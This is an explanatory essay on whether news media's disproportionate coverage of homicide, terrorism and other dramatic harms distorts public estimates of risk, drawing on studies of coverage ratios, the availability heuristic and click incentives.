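# Media attention and the perception of catastrophic risk: does coverage distort public estimates of rare harms?

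## What is claimed, and what would count as distortion

News organisations' coverage of causes of death differs widely from how often people die of them. In the United States in 2023, terrorism killed 16 people, while heart disease killed nearly 2,000 a day. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares death records with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Homicide and terrorism made up more than half of the three outlets' mentions of 15 causes of death, while heart disease and cancer, which caused 56 per cent of the deaths, accounted for 7 per cent of the mentions.

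Many writers conclude from this mismatch that people overestimate the harms that fill the news and underestimate the rest. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage", and Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, collects several similar statements from scholarly and popular books. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, applied the same suspicion to catastrophic risks, meaning low-probability harms that would kill very many people or do comparable damage. They thought judgments of nuclear power were especially likely to be distorted, because it was heavily covered and associated with nuclear war.

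The full claim is a chain of six stages: event, coverage, exposure, inference, estimate and priority. Suppose a tornado kills four people. Newspapers and broadcasters cover it at length, and a woman three states away sees the coverage. She takes it as evidence of how often tornadoes kill, and when a pollster asks her for the yearly national death toll, she gives a number well above the true one. She then favours spending on storm shelters over diabetes clinics.

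Any of these steps can happen without the next. The tornado may lead every news bulletin on an evening when she doesn't watch any. She may read every story and still think the news is a poor guide to how often such things happen. If she does treat the stories as evidence and raises her estimate, she may end up closer to the recorded figure, because her original estimate was far too low. And even a greatly inflated estimate may not change what she wants the government to do if she thinks nobody can do much about tornadoes.

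Researchers dispute whether skewed coverage skews people's estimates of risk. Pachur reanalysed a 1978 study of causes of death together with two later replications, and found that coverage was skewed towards dramatic causes in all three datasets, but estimates were skewed only in the original. A match between coverage and opinion also doesn't prove that coverage shaped opinion because, as Slovic and colleagues pointed out, what people already think is important may influence what the media report.

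### Estimating and worrying

A frequency estimate is a person's number for how often a harm occurs or how probable it is. Concern is how worried the person says they are about it. The two are easy to confuse because many surveys measure only concern. In a 2024 Pew Research survey cited by Our World in Data, 33 per cent of Americans who often get local crime news said they were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 per cent of those who rarely get it. Respondents were not asked to estimate how common crime is, so those who often get crime news may think it is more common than other people do, or they may give the same estimate but worry more. Some presumably follow crime news because they live where there is more crime.

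The availability heuristic is the usual explanation of how news could raise the estimate itself. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) defines it as judging frequency or probability by how easily instances or associations come to mind. Repetition makes things easier to recall, and people using the heuristic infer the reverse, that something easy to recall must have happened often. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the consonants. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

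Ease of recall is normally a decent guide to frequency, because common things are generally easier to remember. It misleads when something other than frequency makes instances memorable, and heavy coverage could do that. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that many people must have felt that an accidental thermonuclear war was more likely after seeing a film that vividly portrayed one. They offered this as an everyday observation, but their experiments used problems with countable answers, about things such as letters, word lists and paths through a diagram.

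Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems to have no relevant past, people imagine scenarios that lead from the present to the outcome, and use how plausible those scenarios are, or how hard they are to come up with, as a clue to how likely the outcome is. Slovic and colleagues concluded that attempts to reassure the public can therefore backfire. An engineer who explains how improbable each possible leak from a nuclear waste store is may leave the audience thinking they had never realised so many things could go wrong.

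The examples people recall when they use the availability heuristic can come from personal experience instead of the media. Tversky and Kahneman's first example is a person who judges the local divorce rate by recalling divorces among acquaintances. Someone could therefore rely entirely on availability without being influenced by coverage. Pachur thinks something close to this happens with causes of death, since people's estimates followed the deaths they could recall from their own social circles.

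People's concern about a hazard depends on more than how often it causes harm. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. For the 25 with usable death figures, the experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that "risk" seemed to mean yearly fatalities to them. Lay ratings followed deaths only moderately. The students' and League members' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from a combination of how much they dreaded the hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Slovic's 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, reduced a longer list of such characteristics to two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, and concluded that they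 shape lay perceptions of risk more than expected deaths do. Dread has the greater influence. Unfamiliarity matters especially after an accident, when a small mishap in a poorly understood technology can look like a warning of worse.

Part of the gap between experts and the public was still a difference in estimates of deaths. Almost 40 per cent of the respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. Dread of a reactor, however, is not an estimate, so a death count cannot show it to be mistaken.

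Someone who knows exactly how many people die from terrorism and from heart attacks, and still cares more about a terrorist killing, does not have a distorted estimate of either risk. They may think murder is worse than illness, or a death at thirty worse than one at eighty-five. An attack is also a reason to expect another, since the people who planned it may still be free. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) object on related grounds to the technical definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. That definition implies that society should be indifferent between a frequent small loss and a rare enormous one with the same expected value. Most people are not indifferent, and Kasperson and colleagues consider some of their reasons legitimate, such as fairness and whether the victims accepted the risk voluntarily.

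Others think priorities should follow death tolls more closely. In 1979, Cohen and Lee ranked hazards by how much each reduces life expectancy, and proposed that society's priorities should roughly follow that ranking. Slovic and colleagues replied that a comparison of hazards does not by itself require any particular decision. This is a disagreement about values, but it becomes one about estimation when someone defends a priority with a number that records can refute, for instance by saying that terrorism kills more Americans than heart disease does.

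Kasperson and colleagues also tried to connect the psychology of risk with the behaviour of institutions. In their framework, the social amplification of risk, which they called "fledgling", scientists, news media, public agencies, activist groups and circles of friends all act as "stations" that strengthen or weaken signals about a hazard as they pass them on. A large volume of information, disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and loaded symbols should all amplify the public response. The effects then spread to parties who had no part in the original event. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including cheese from rival French producers, fell by over 25 per cent. Society can also attenuate a risk, as with indoor radon and smoking. The framework gives no rule for predicting which hazards will be amplified or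 attenuated, or by how much, and it leaves open whether people's estimates of frequency change or only their level of concern.

They also denied that there is a "true" risk as opposed to a "distorted" one. That is defensible if risk means the whole social experience of a hazard, but much harder to defend if it means the number of people tornadoes kill in a year, which a person can get wrong. Either way, anyone who calls an estimate distorted needs a standard from outside the framework.

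### Four benchmarks

Four benchmarks are available for judging whether public estimates are distorted: death statistics, expert opinion, the judgment of forecasters with a scored record, and whether those estimates shift when coverage changes in ways that carry no information about the risk.

Death statistics are the most natural benchmark wherever a harm recurs often enough to have a base rate (a frequency in a population taken from records). It is harder to decide what a person's estimate means. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people about the lethality of influenza in different ways. People who estimated the death rate directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. People who were first told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year, and then estimated how many die, gave answers equivalent to 6 per 100,000.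 A researcher could therefore report a large error or a small one depending on how the question was worded.

There is also a statistical objection. Benjamin and Dougan (1997), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, argue that the data first used to show biased estimates do not rule out unbiased ones, once we account for how little information people have. Perhaps people know their own risks and have little reason to learn the rest. Armantier (2006), in *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, tested this and found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones to a similar degree, whether they were estimating for their own age group or for the whole population. The answers about their own age group were more uniform and better ordered, though, so a weaker version of the idea is still plausible.

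Expert opinion can stand in where records are thin, but it is less authoritative than it looks. In *Rating the Risks*, expert ratings closely matched annual deaths, which shows that the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths, but not that they estimate deaths better than other people. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than lay people, or even differently. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared the two groups directly and found that both ordered lethal events by likelihood quite well. Experts can also be badly overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave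 a range that should have had an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

Death statistics cannot establish the risk of an event that has never happened, because a count of zero is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. If a disaster has the same 3 per cent chance of occurring every year, a hundred years will still pass without one about one time in twenty, so a century without the disaster does little to distinguish a risk of 3 per cent a year from one of 3 in a million. There is also no record that could confirm or refute expert opinion. The physicist John Holdren argued in 1976 that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis makes the tiny probability it yields meaningless. An expert's figure for an unprecedented disaster may be the best available, but it is still an estimate that needs checking.

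Forecasters whose earlier predictions have been checked against what happened at least bring evidence of skill on other questions. The most accurate are called superforecasters. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity over short and long periods. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and both had done much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad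 by July 2025, when it did so.

More seriously, accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with what participants believed about risks by 2100. A good record is therefore little help in choosing between long-run estimates, which can differ greatly. A separate Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. A public estimate of 5 per cent would be a quarter of the first figure and about 40 times the second.

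Sensitivity to uninformative coverage avoids the need for a correct figure. Tversky and Kahneman closed their paper with the thought behind it: the true probability of a unique event is unknowable, yet reliance on heuristics biases people's estimates in knowable ways. Suppose two similar groups have the same evidence about a hazard, and one of them also sees ten retellings of a story that both already know. The retellings add nothing, so an undistorted estimate should satisfy

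P(harm | evidence, retellings) = P(harm | evidence).

If the two groups' average estimates differ by more than chance would explain, coverage has shifted at least one group's average without good reason. The test works equally well for nuclear war and tornadoes.

This standard cannot show which group is nearer the truth, or whether both are far too low. A film that raises somebody's estimate from 1 per cent to 2 per cent has distorted it by this standard, even if the right answer is 10 per cent. Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to establish that extra coverage carries no information, since editors sometimes run more stories about a hazard because scientists have learned something new about it. People can also disagree about how much an event reveals about the risk. Some took the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while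 others concluded that the safety systems had worked.

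## How far news coverage departs from actual deaths

In the 1970s, researchers began counting the deaths reported in newspapers. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues examined alternate months of the Eugene Register-Guard, an Oregon daily, from 1975. The newspaper reported 278 homicide deaths and only 111 deaths from disease, although disease killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did. In those 184 days it reported no deaths from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis, but 36 from tornadoes, possibly every tornado death in the country during those months. Combs and Slovic (1979) found similar biases in two newspapers on opposite coasts. According to Slovic and colleagues, there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long.

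Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, published a much larger count in 2025. He used 823,406 articles from major US news outlets from 1999 to 2020, and monthly death counts for 14 causes. *Death in the news* reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Terrorism therefore received about 11,600 times as much coverage per death as heart disease. Gardiner and Allan, writing about this study in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, wrongly put terrorism at 0.00008 per cent of deaths. That would be a few dozen people in 22 years, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 alone killed nearly 3,000. The figure makes sense as a proportion, which would be 0.008 per cent.

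Isch also asked whether coverage of a cause rises and falls with the number of people it kills. Changes in deaths accounted for only about 2 per cent of the changes in coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to deaths from it, while coverage of cancer showed no visible relation to cancer deaths. The low figure is weaker evidence of distortion than it seems, because the death counts are monthly. Deaths from heart disease rise every winter, for example, but few editors would see that as a reason to run more articles about it in January. The differences between causes in how much coverage they receive relative to deaths are harder to justify, because they persist over two decades.

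### The overrepresentation ratio

Our World in Data's comparison for 2023 covers 15 causes, which together accounted for 76 per cent of American deaths that year. Its main measure, the overrepresentation ratio, is a cause's share of news coverage divided by its share of deaths:

overrepresentation ratio = (articles on the cause ÷ articles on all 15 causes) ÷ (deaths from the cause ÷ deaths from all 15 causes)

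The ratio of a cause's share of coverage to its share of deaths is 1 when coverage is proportional to deaths. Heart disease caused 29 per cent of the deaths but received 2.8 per cent of the coverage in the New York Times, a ratio of about 0.1. Coverage of accidents was close to proportional, with 9.7 per cent of the coverage and 7.8 per cent of the deaths. Our World in Data gives a ratio of 43 for homicide and 18,240 for terrorism.

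The terrorism ratio of 18,240 is consistent with the published death counts, although it looks like a misprint. Terrorism caused 16 of the 2,350,117 deaths from the 15 causes, or 0.00068 per cent, so the ratio implies that it received about 12.4 per cent of the coverage. Homicide caused just under 1 per cent of the deaths, so its ratio of 43 implies a little over 40 per cent of the coverage. The two shares add up to slightly more than half, as they should.

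The outlets' political leanings made little difference. Fox News gave somewhat more of its coverage to homicide and the New York Times somewhat more to terrorism, but the two outlets' coverage was far more similar to each other's than to the death records. When Our World in Data repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources, it found more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism, but the overall pattern was the same.

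Dividing one cause's ratio by another's gives their relative coverage per death, which makes it possible to compare studies that used different methods. For homicide relative to heart disease, the result is about 220 in the Eugene newspaper of 1975, about 110 in Isch's data and about 445 in the New York Times of 2023. These results are fairly similar, given that the counts were made decades apart and one counted reported deaths while the others counted articles. For terrorism relative to heart disease, the result is 11,600 in Isch's data and about 190,000 in the New York Times. The homicide finding is solid, at least as an order of magnitude, but the size of the terrorism figure depends heavily on the method of measurement.

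### What counts as a mention

Our World in Data searched Media Cloud, an open database of news articles, for keywords related to each cause of death. It counted an article only if those words appeared more than once, to exclude passing mentions such as the cause of death in an obituary. This rule often halved the number of matching articles, and it shrank the already small categories of cancer, stroke and kidney disease more than most others. Counting single mentions would therefore make coverage look slightly less skewed, though Our World in Data found that this made little difference.

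A bigger problem is that the keyword searches count irrelevant articles. An article that uses "crime" twice and "assault" once counts as homicide coverage even if nobody died. The homicide keywords also include "shooting" and "killing", which occur in reports of wars, and an article about a terrorist murder can count under both homicide and terrorism. The disease searches are loose too, since an article about insulin prices counts as coverage of diabetes. Our World in Data thinks that irrelevant articles turn up at similar rates for every cause. The homicide search appears to be much looser than the others, but even so, more than 97 per cent of its articles would have to be irrelevant to bring the ratio down to 1.

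Changing how causes are classified affects the comparison more. In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) sorted deaths by underlying cause, such as diet, tobacco or firearms, instead of by diagnosis. Poor diet received the most coverage in Media Cloud, about 1.1 million mentions a year, ahead of motor vehicles and of firearms, which had about 841,000. Tobacco received the least, about 169,000, although it caused nearly 16 per cent of deaths. Coverage was still unrelated to deaths, with a rank correlation of −0.02, but the most covered cause was not a dramatic one. An article about salt or obesity may inform readers about heart disease more than an article about a heart attack does, yet a search for "heart disease" can miss such an article.

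Some evidence also suggests that coverage follows mortality more closely among diseases. *Online health information*, a content analysis of British and American newspapers, supports an earlier suggestion by Adelman and Verbrugge that the deadliest diseases get the most coverage. However, its sample included only articles about health information on the internet.

### Which year, and whose deaths

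The terrorism ratio is unstable because it divides by only 16 deaths. One more attack that killed 16 people would have halved it, even if coverage had stayed the same. Coverage in 2023 was also unusual, because Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel that October. Our World in Data's search includes terrorism in foreign conflicts, so its ratio divides coverage of terrorism anywhere in the world by deaths in the United States alone.

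In the table, terrorism's share of New York Times coverage stays at 12.4 per cent and only its share of deaths changes. The worldwide share of deaths comes from Nieman Lab (2019).

| Deaths used for the comparison | Overrepresentation ratio |
|---|---|
| 16 American deaths, as in 2023 | 18,240 |
| About 135 American deaths a year (the toll of 11 September 2001 spread over Isch's 22 years) | about 2,200 |
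| 0.06 per cent of all deaths worldwide, as in 2016 | about 200 |
| Nearly 3,000 American deaths in one year, as in 2001 | about 100 |

These figures are rough, since coverage would not have stayed the same in a year like 2001, but they explain why published ratios vary so much. Media Cloud's summary of Our World in Data's work gives "nearly 4,000" for terrorism, which probably comes from a 2019 comparison that used the New York Times and the Guardian. Terrorism is heavily overrepresented in every version, but the figure of 18,000 is not a stable property of American journalism.

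The choice of year also affects other causes, because big stories displace smaller ones. Bryce (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, examined 20 years of American risk news and found that the War on Terror and COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks. A cause may therefore look neglected in 2002 or 2020 mainly because one of these stories displaced it.

### Whether deaths are the right denominator

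Our World in Data does not argue that coverage should match deaths exactly, and notes that a newspaper constantly covering kidney failure would soon go out of business. A better reason for a mismatch than readers' boredom is that counting all deaths as equal is itself a value judgment, as Slovic and Weber (2002) point out in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*. Counting years of life lost would give more weight to the deaths of young people, and so narrow the gap between homicide and heart disease.

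Coverage could also be judged by whether it focuses on preventable deaths, since a report is more useful if somebody can act on it. There may be little anyone can do to prevent a death from heart failure at 95, but many earlier deaths from heart disease are preventable, so this standard does not obviously favour the causes that newspapers prefer. Isch labelled the remedies mentioned in 1,540 articles and found that articles about sensational risks often discussed policy, while articles about chronic illness concentrated on what individuals could do, such as diet and exercise. If governments could do as much about heart disease as about murder, newspapers are leaving out part of what readers need to know about heart disease.

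Intent matters because a killer may strike again and because the public has to judge how the police and courts respond. Slovic and Weber describe the poisoning of Tylenol capsules with cyanide, which killed seven people and led to more than 125,000 stories in the American print media, or about 18,000 per death. While poisoned bottles might still have been on the shelves, a warning was valuable to everyone who had Tylenol at home, but the last hundred thousand stories probably added little to it.

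Per death, the New York Times gave homicide 445 times as much coverage as heart disease in 2023. A reader who believes that a homicide deserves 50 times the coverage of a death from heart disease would still conclude that homicide got about nine times too much, relative to heart disease. Some people may think the full ratio is justified, but few of those who defend crime coverage have said so.

### Catastrophes that seldom happen

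It is harder to account for how many people a hazard could kill, because one year's deaths are almost no guide to that. A type of disaster that killed a million Americans once in a thousand years on average, at random, would have a long-run toll of 1,000 deaths a year, or about 0.03 per cent of American deaths at the 2023 level. In almost every year, though, it would kill nobody, so its share of deaths would be zero and a single article about it would make the overrepresentation ratio infinite. In the year when it struck, it would cause about a quarter of all deaths, and the ratio could not exceed about 4 even if newspapers covered no other cause. Judged one year at a time, coverage would look far too high for centuries and roughly proportionate only in the year of the disaster, when it could no longer help prevent the deaths.

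The long-run average is a fairer denominator. If the imaginary disaster received 1 per cent of the coverage every year, its ratio would be about 31, somewhat lower than the ratio for homicide. This assumes that the disaster happens once in a thousand years. If it happens once in a century, the ratio is about 3, and if it happens once in ten thousand years, about 310. The historical record would rarely show which frequency is right, since even a century without the disaster is compatible with all three.

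Terrorism killed 16 people in 2023, but that does not rule out a future attack much worse than the one in 2001, and part of the coverage is about preventing such an attack. The ratio of coverage to deaths cannot be used for a risk that has caused no deaths. A critic who thinks newspapers exaggerate such a risk needs an estimate of its probability, and it is hard to find a benchmark for that estimate.

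### Coverage of individual disasters

Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996) found little sign that newspapers favour the dramatic. In *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, they examined what predicted the amount of coverage given to each of 128 hazard events. Only objective measures of severity, such as casualties and damage, had a statistically significant effect; emotional content, which they had expected to matter, did not. They also compared the original stories and headlines with factual summaries of the events to check whether the wording exaggerated the hazards. The full stories were on balance less emotional than the summaries, even for nuclear and toxic hazards. This may be partly because reporters quote officials, who tend to come across as more responsible than the summaries alone would suggest.

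*Media underplay technology hazards* quotes Freudenburg as concluding that journalists "may, in fact, be underplaying the dangers" of technology. This goes further than the evidence, because a modest effect of emotional content could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a sample of 128 events, and coverage can be calm in tone but still excessive in volume. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* also analysed 128 hazard events, apparently the same ones, and concluded that social processes, as well as physical damage, substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts. Both findings could be true if coverage followed casualties while the public reaction depended on other things.

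Freudenburg's result is also compatible with Isch's. Isch compared causes of death, whereas Freudenburg and colleagues compared hazard events that were all of a kind that newspapers cover. Among such events, an explosion that kills fifty people may well receive more coverage than one that kills five. A sample of hazard events would include no deaths from heart disease, because those happen one at a time.

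## Why rare and bad events get published, clicked and passed on

Most people hear about a murder or a tornado only after others have decided it deserves attention. Editors choose which events to publish, audiences choose which stories to open, and some readers pass on part of what they read. Each choice can favour rare events, bad events or both. An editor who only wants to tell readers what they don't already know will prefer rare events, even without a preference for bad news.

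### Editors and surprise

According to an old newsroom saying, a man biting a dog is news, but a dog biting a man isn't. *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* (Nimark, 2014) builds this idea into a model of the economy in which people are more likely to receive signals about unusual events. Such signals can increase both uncertainty and disagreement among the people who receive them.

Nobody can keep track of every event that might affect them, so people rely on news providers, who watch many events and report a few (Nimark and Pitschner, 2016, *Delegated Information Choice*). The providers choose what to report after the events have happened. A subscriber to daily rainfall figures gets them whether it rains or not, but a newspaper reader gets whatever turned out to matter most that day. In *News media and delegated information choice*, Nimark and Pitschner (2019) prove that people can always reduce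 their uncertainty by delegating the choice in this way, and that the choice of stories is itself informative. If a San Francisco newspaper always covers important local events, and one morning it contains only stories about New York, a reader can conclude that nothing important has happened in San Francisco.

Newspapers usually specialise. Nimark and Pitschner classified the topics of 14,817 front-page articles that 17 American newspapers published from August to October in 2001 and 2008. The Wall Street Journal gave the financial crisis more than twice as much coverage as the average newspaper. But in the days after the 11 September attacks and after Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, most of the newspapers gave the event more coverage than any other topic. In Nimark and Pitschner's model, this happens because people want to predict what others will do. Someone in San Francisco with no money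 on Wall Street still wants to know about a crash there if it will change how everyone else behaves. News of a catastrophe therefore reaches nearly all newspaper readers. Both periods contained enormous events, though, so these data illustrate the model more than they test it.

Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *What is Newsworthy?*, tested a similar idea on much more data. They imagine a benevolent news outlet that cares only about its audience. A viewer has to act on something uncertain. Without a report she acts on what she already expected, and with a report she acts on the facts. The outlet should run the report when

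loss from acting on expectations − loss from acting on the facts ≥ cost of reporting.

An outlet that reports one event gives up the value of whatever else it could have reported. Taking this into account, Armona and colleagues prove that the chance of a report rises with the event's score under a "proper scoring rule", the kind of formula that statisticians use to penalise forecasts that fit the outcome badly. For a yes-or-no event that the audience expects with probability p, their preferred rule gives a score of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If p is 1 per cent, the scores are about 0.98 and 0.0001, so the event is about 9,800 times as newsworthy when it happens as when it doesn't. The score doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad, so a medical breakthrough that the audience considered 1 per cent likely scores as highly as an equally unlikely disaster.

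The argument from surprise justifies leaving most deaths from common causes, such as heart disease, unreported only if the public already has a fair idea of how common those deaths are. Another day's toll from heart disease is not news to people who know the usual figure, but many people may not know it. If an outlet knows that its viewers imagine a much lower toll, then under the same model an ordinary day's toll is well worth reporting.

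To test the model, Armona and colleagues used summaries of the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC between 1968 and 2013. They examined reports on the stock market, unemployment, the weather and American military casualties, and estimated what a reasonable viewer would have expected on each date. The programmes were more likely to cover each of the four topics when its figures were surprising. For example, they covered unusually dry days as well as unusually wet ones.

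Surprise also accounted for much of what looked like a preference for bad news. The programmes were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen. After Armona and colleagues controlled for surprise, the difference fell to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Large rises in unemployment are more common than large falls, so an editor who reports every large change will report more bad news than good. This result does not rule out a preference for bad news, because a modest bias could easily go undetected. The same method reduced an apparent bias towards covering casualties in Iraq over those in Afghanistan from 10 points to −1.1.

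Research on German television news separates the same two explanations. The country's main share index, the DAX, did about 20 points worse on average on days when the nightly news mentioned it than on other days. *Stock Market Performance in the Media* (2026) attributes part of the pattern to a preference for big news, since large movements in either direction were more likely to get coverage than small ones. This held even without the most extreme days, and after controlling for events such as interest-rate changes.

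Surprise explains the coverage of tornadoes and terrorism better than the coverage of homicide. The United States has roughly 60 homicides a day, so one more is not surprising nationally. When a national newspaper reports one, the surprise has to lie in the particulars, such as who the victim was, or in the place, if murders are rare there. Armona and colleagues compared days on which the same kind of figure came out, and compared two wars whose casualties they could count in the same way. Their results therefore do not show how much coverage a murder should get relative to a heart attack.

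### What audiences click

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad news more attention or weight than equally strong good news. Some of the best evidence that it affects what people read comes from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random to see which got the most clicks.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained records of 22,743 of these randomised tests, which Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered about 105,000 headline versions and more than 370 million impressions (the number of times a headline appeared on someone's screen). The main analysis used the 12,448 tests that compared different headlines for the same story, with over 205 million impressions and 2.8 million clicks.

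For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word (such as "wrong", "bad" or "awful") raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 per cent. A typical headline shown 100,000 times would therefore get about 1,390 clicks, and one more negative word would raise that to about 1,422.

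Other differences between headlines can affect clicks far more than a negative word does. For a story about a little girl and five cartoons, Upworthy tested four headlines that each contained one negative word, and their click rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 per cent. An editor could not have noticed the effect of a negative word in a single test. The average headline got about 52 clicks, so a negative word added about one click, while chance would typically move the total by about seven. Editors who learned to write negative headlines must have done so from many tests or from common practice.

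Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks. Sadness words did, but anger words had no clear effect and fear words reduced clicks, which counts against the idea that fear sells. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and clicking is private.

Upworthy was also an unusual publisher in that it presented itself as a positive news outlet. The topics Robertson and colleagues identified in its stories included entertainment, parenting and women's rights, but not crime or disasters. Negative words had the strongest effect in headlines about government and the economy, the closest Upworthy came to hard news. Because the tests compared only headlines for the same story, they cannot show whether people would rather read about a murder than about a heart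 attack.

The click records also cannot show how much people differ, because they give only totals for each headline. A small average effect could combine a strong attraction to bad news in some people with indifference or dislike in others. The records do not show what people felt either. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier findings that negative news increases physiological arousal, but they warn against inferring readers' feelings from their clicks.

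Earlier research gave reasons to expect either positive or negative wording to make headlines more successful. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a study of thousands of online headline experiments, cites evidence that people generally use more positive than negative language, including on Twitter, and evidence that bad events affect memory and impressions more than good ones do.

### What click incentives do to the news

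Clicks affect what appears in the news only if journalists respond to them. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues tested this at a Kenyan news outlet by randomly assigning writers to contracts that paid them by the click or by the article. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on online news, reports that writers paid by the click produced less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories, and used less positive language in both headlines and articles. Unlike the Upworthy tests, this experiment shows that how writers are paid can change which stories they write.

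*How digital media markets amplify news sentiment* (Berger, 2024) registered a similar experiment that randomly assigned journalists to a flat payment or to payment by the click. According to Capozza and colleagues, the German journalists who took part wrote more negative and more emotional headlines when they had a financial incentive to attract attention. These headlines drew more attention, but readers learned less.

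In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) had freelance professionals write about scientific findings and gave some of them an incentive to attract attention. Those with the incentive passed on less information but did not make more factual errors. Coverage of rare harms could be skewed in the same way even if every article were accurate.

An outlet that depends on subscriptions, however, may have good reason not to choose stories only for the clicks they attract. In a review, Capozza and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer, who used near-random variation in when readers met a paywall to find out which articles led them to subscribe. Readers were very willing to pay for hard news, such as local politics and public health, and engagement data greatly understated the demand for investigative journalism. The review also describes a study by Bhuller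 and colleagues, which found that as broadband spread in Norway and newspaper revenues fell, local outlets reduced their share of tabloid content and published more serious news that other sites were unlikely to duplicate.

A news outlet funded mainly by subscriptions may still cover deaths very unevenly. The New York Times gets about 69 per cent of its revenue from subscriptions and 20 per cent from advertising, yet its coverage in 2023 was about as skewed towards homicide and terrorism as that of Fox News. Revenue from clicks therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the skew.

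### Did clicks create the skew?

Headlines have become more negative during the internet era. The Max Planck Society's *Journalism* describes an analysis of around 40 million headlines from English-language news outlets over two decades. The researchers link changes in headline wording to competition for attention, since publishers can count the clicks on each online headline but had no such measure in print. In the trade press, Fiedorek's *Clickbait Uncovered* describes a trend towards longer, more emotional and more negative headlines, including at reputable outlets. *How should we approach negative news in the media?* also reports that negative sentiment in news content and headlines appears to have risen.

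A trend over two decades is weak evidence about its cause, because events, outlets and journalistic fashions all changed over the same period. Berger's comparison of online headlines with their print counterparts is stronger evidence. Capozza and colleagues report that the online versions were more negative and more emotional, and a change in world events cannot easily explain a difference between two headlines for the same journalism. But this difference is only in wording, and a newspaper could make all its headlines gloomier without changing how many articles it publishes about murder or diabetes.

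Newspapers covered some causes of death disproportionately before editors could track clicks. In 1975, the Eugene Register-Guard already favoured homicide over disease. Capozza and colleagues explain that print publishers knew their circulation and something about their readers, but not which articles people bought the newspaper for. The wider commercial turn in American journalism also seems to have come too late to explain the skew. McManus (1995), in *A Market-Based Model of News Production*, places the evidence for a shift from craft norms towards serving the marketplace in the mid-1980s.

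The 1975 figures rule out online metrics as the origin of the skew, but audiences may still have contributed to it. Newspapers in the 1970s also had to sell copies, and they earned at least twice as much from advertisers, who paid to reach their readers, as from the readers themselves. Editors who believed that crime sold newspapers could act on that belief without measuring anything. Some may also have covered crime because they thought it was important, or because newspapers had always covered it. The 1975 figures cannot distinguish between these motives.

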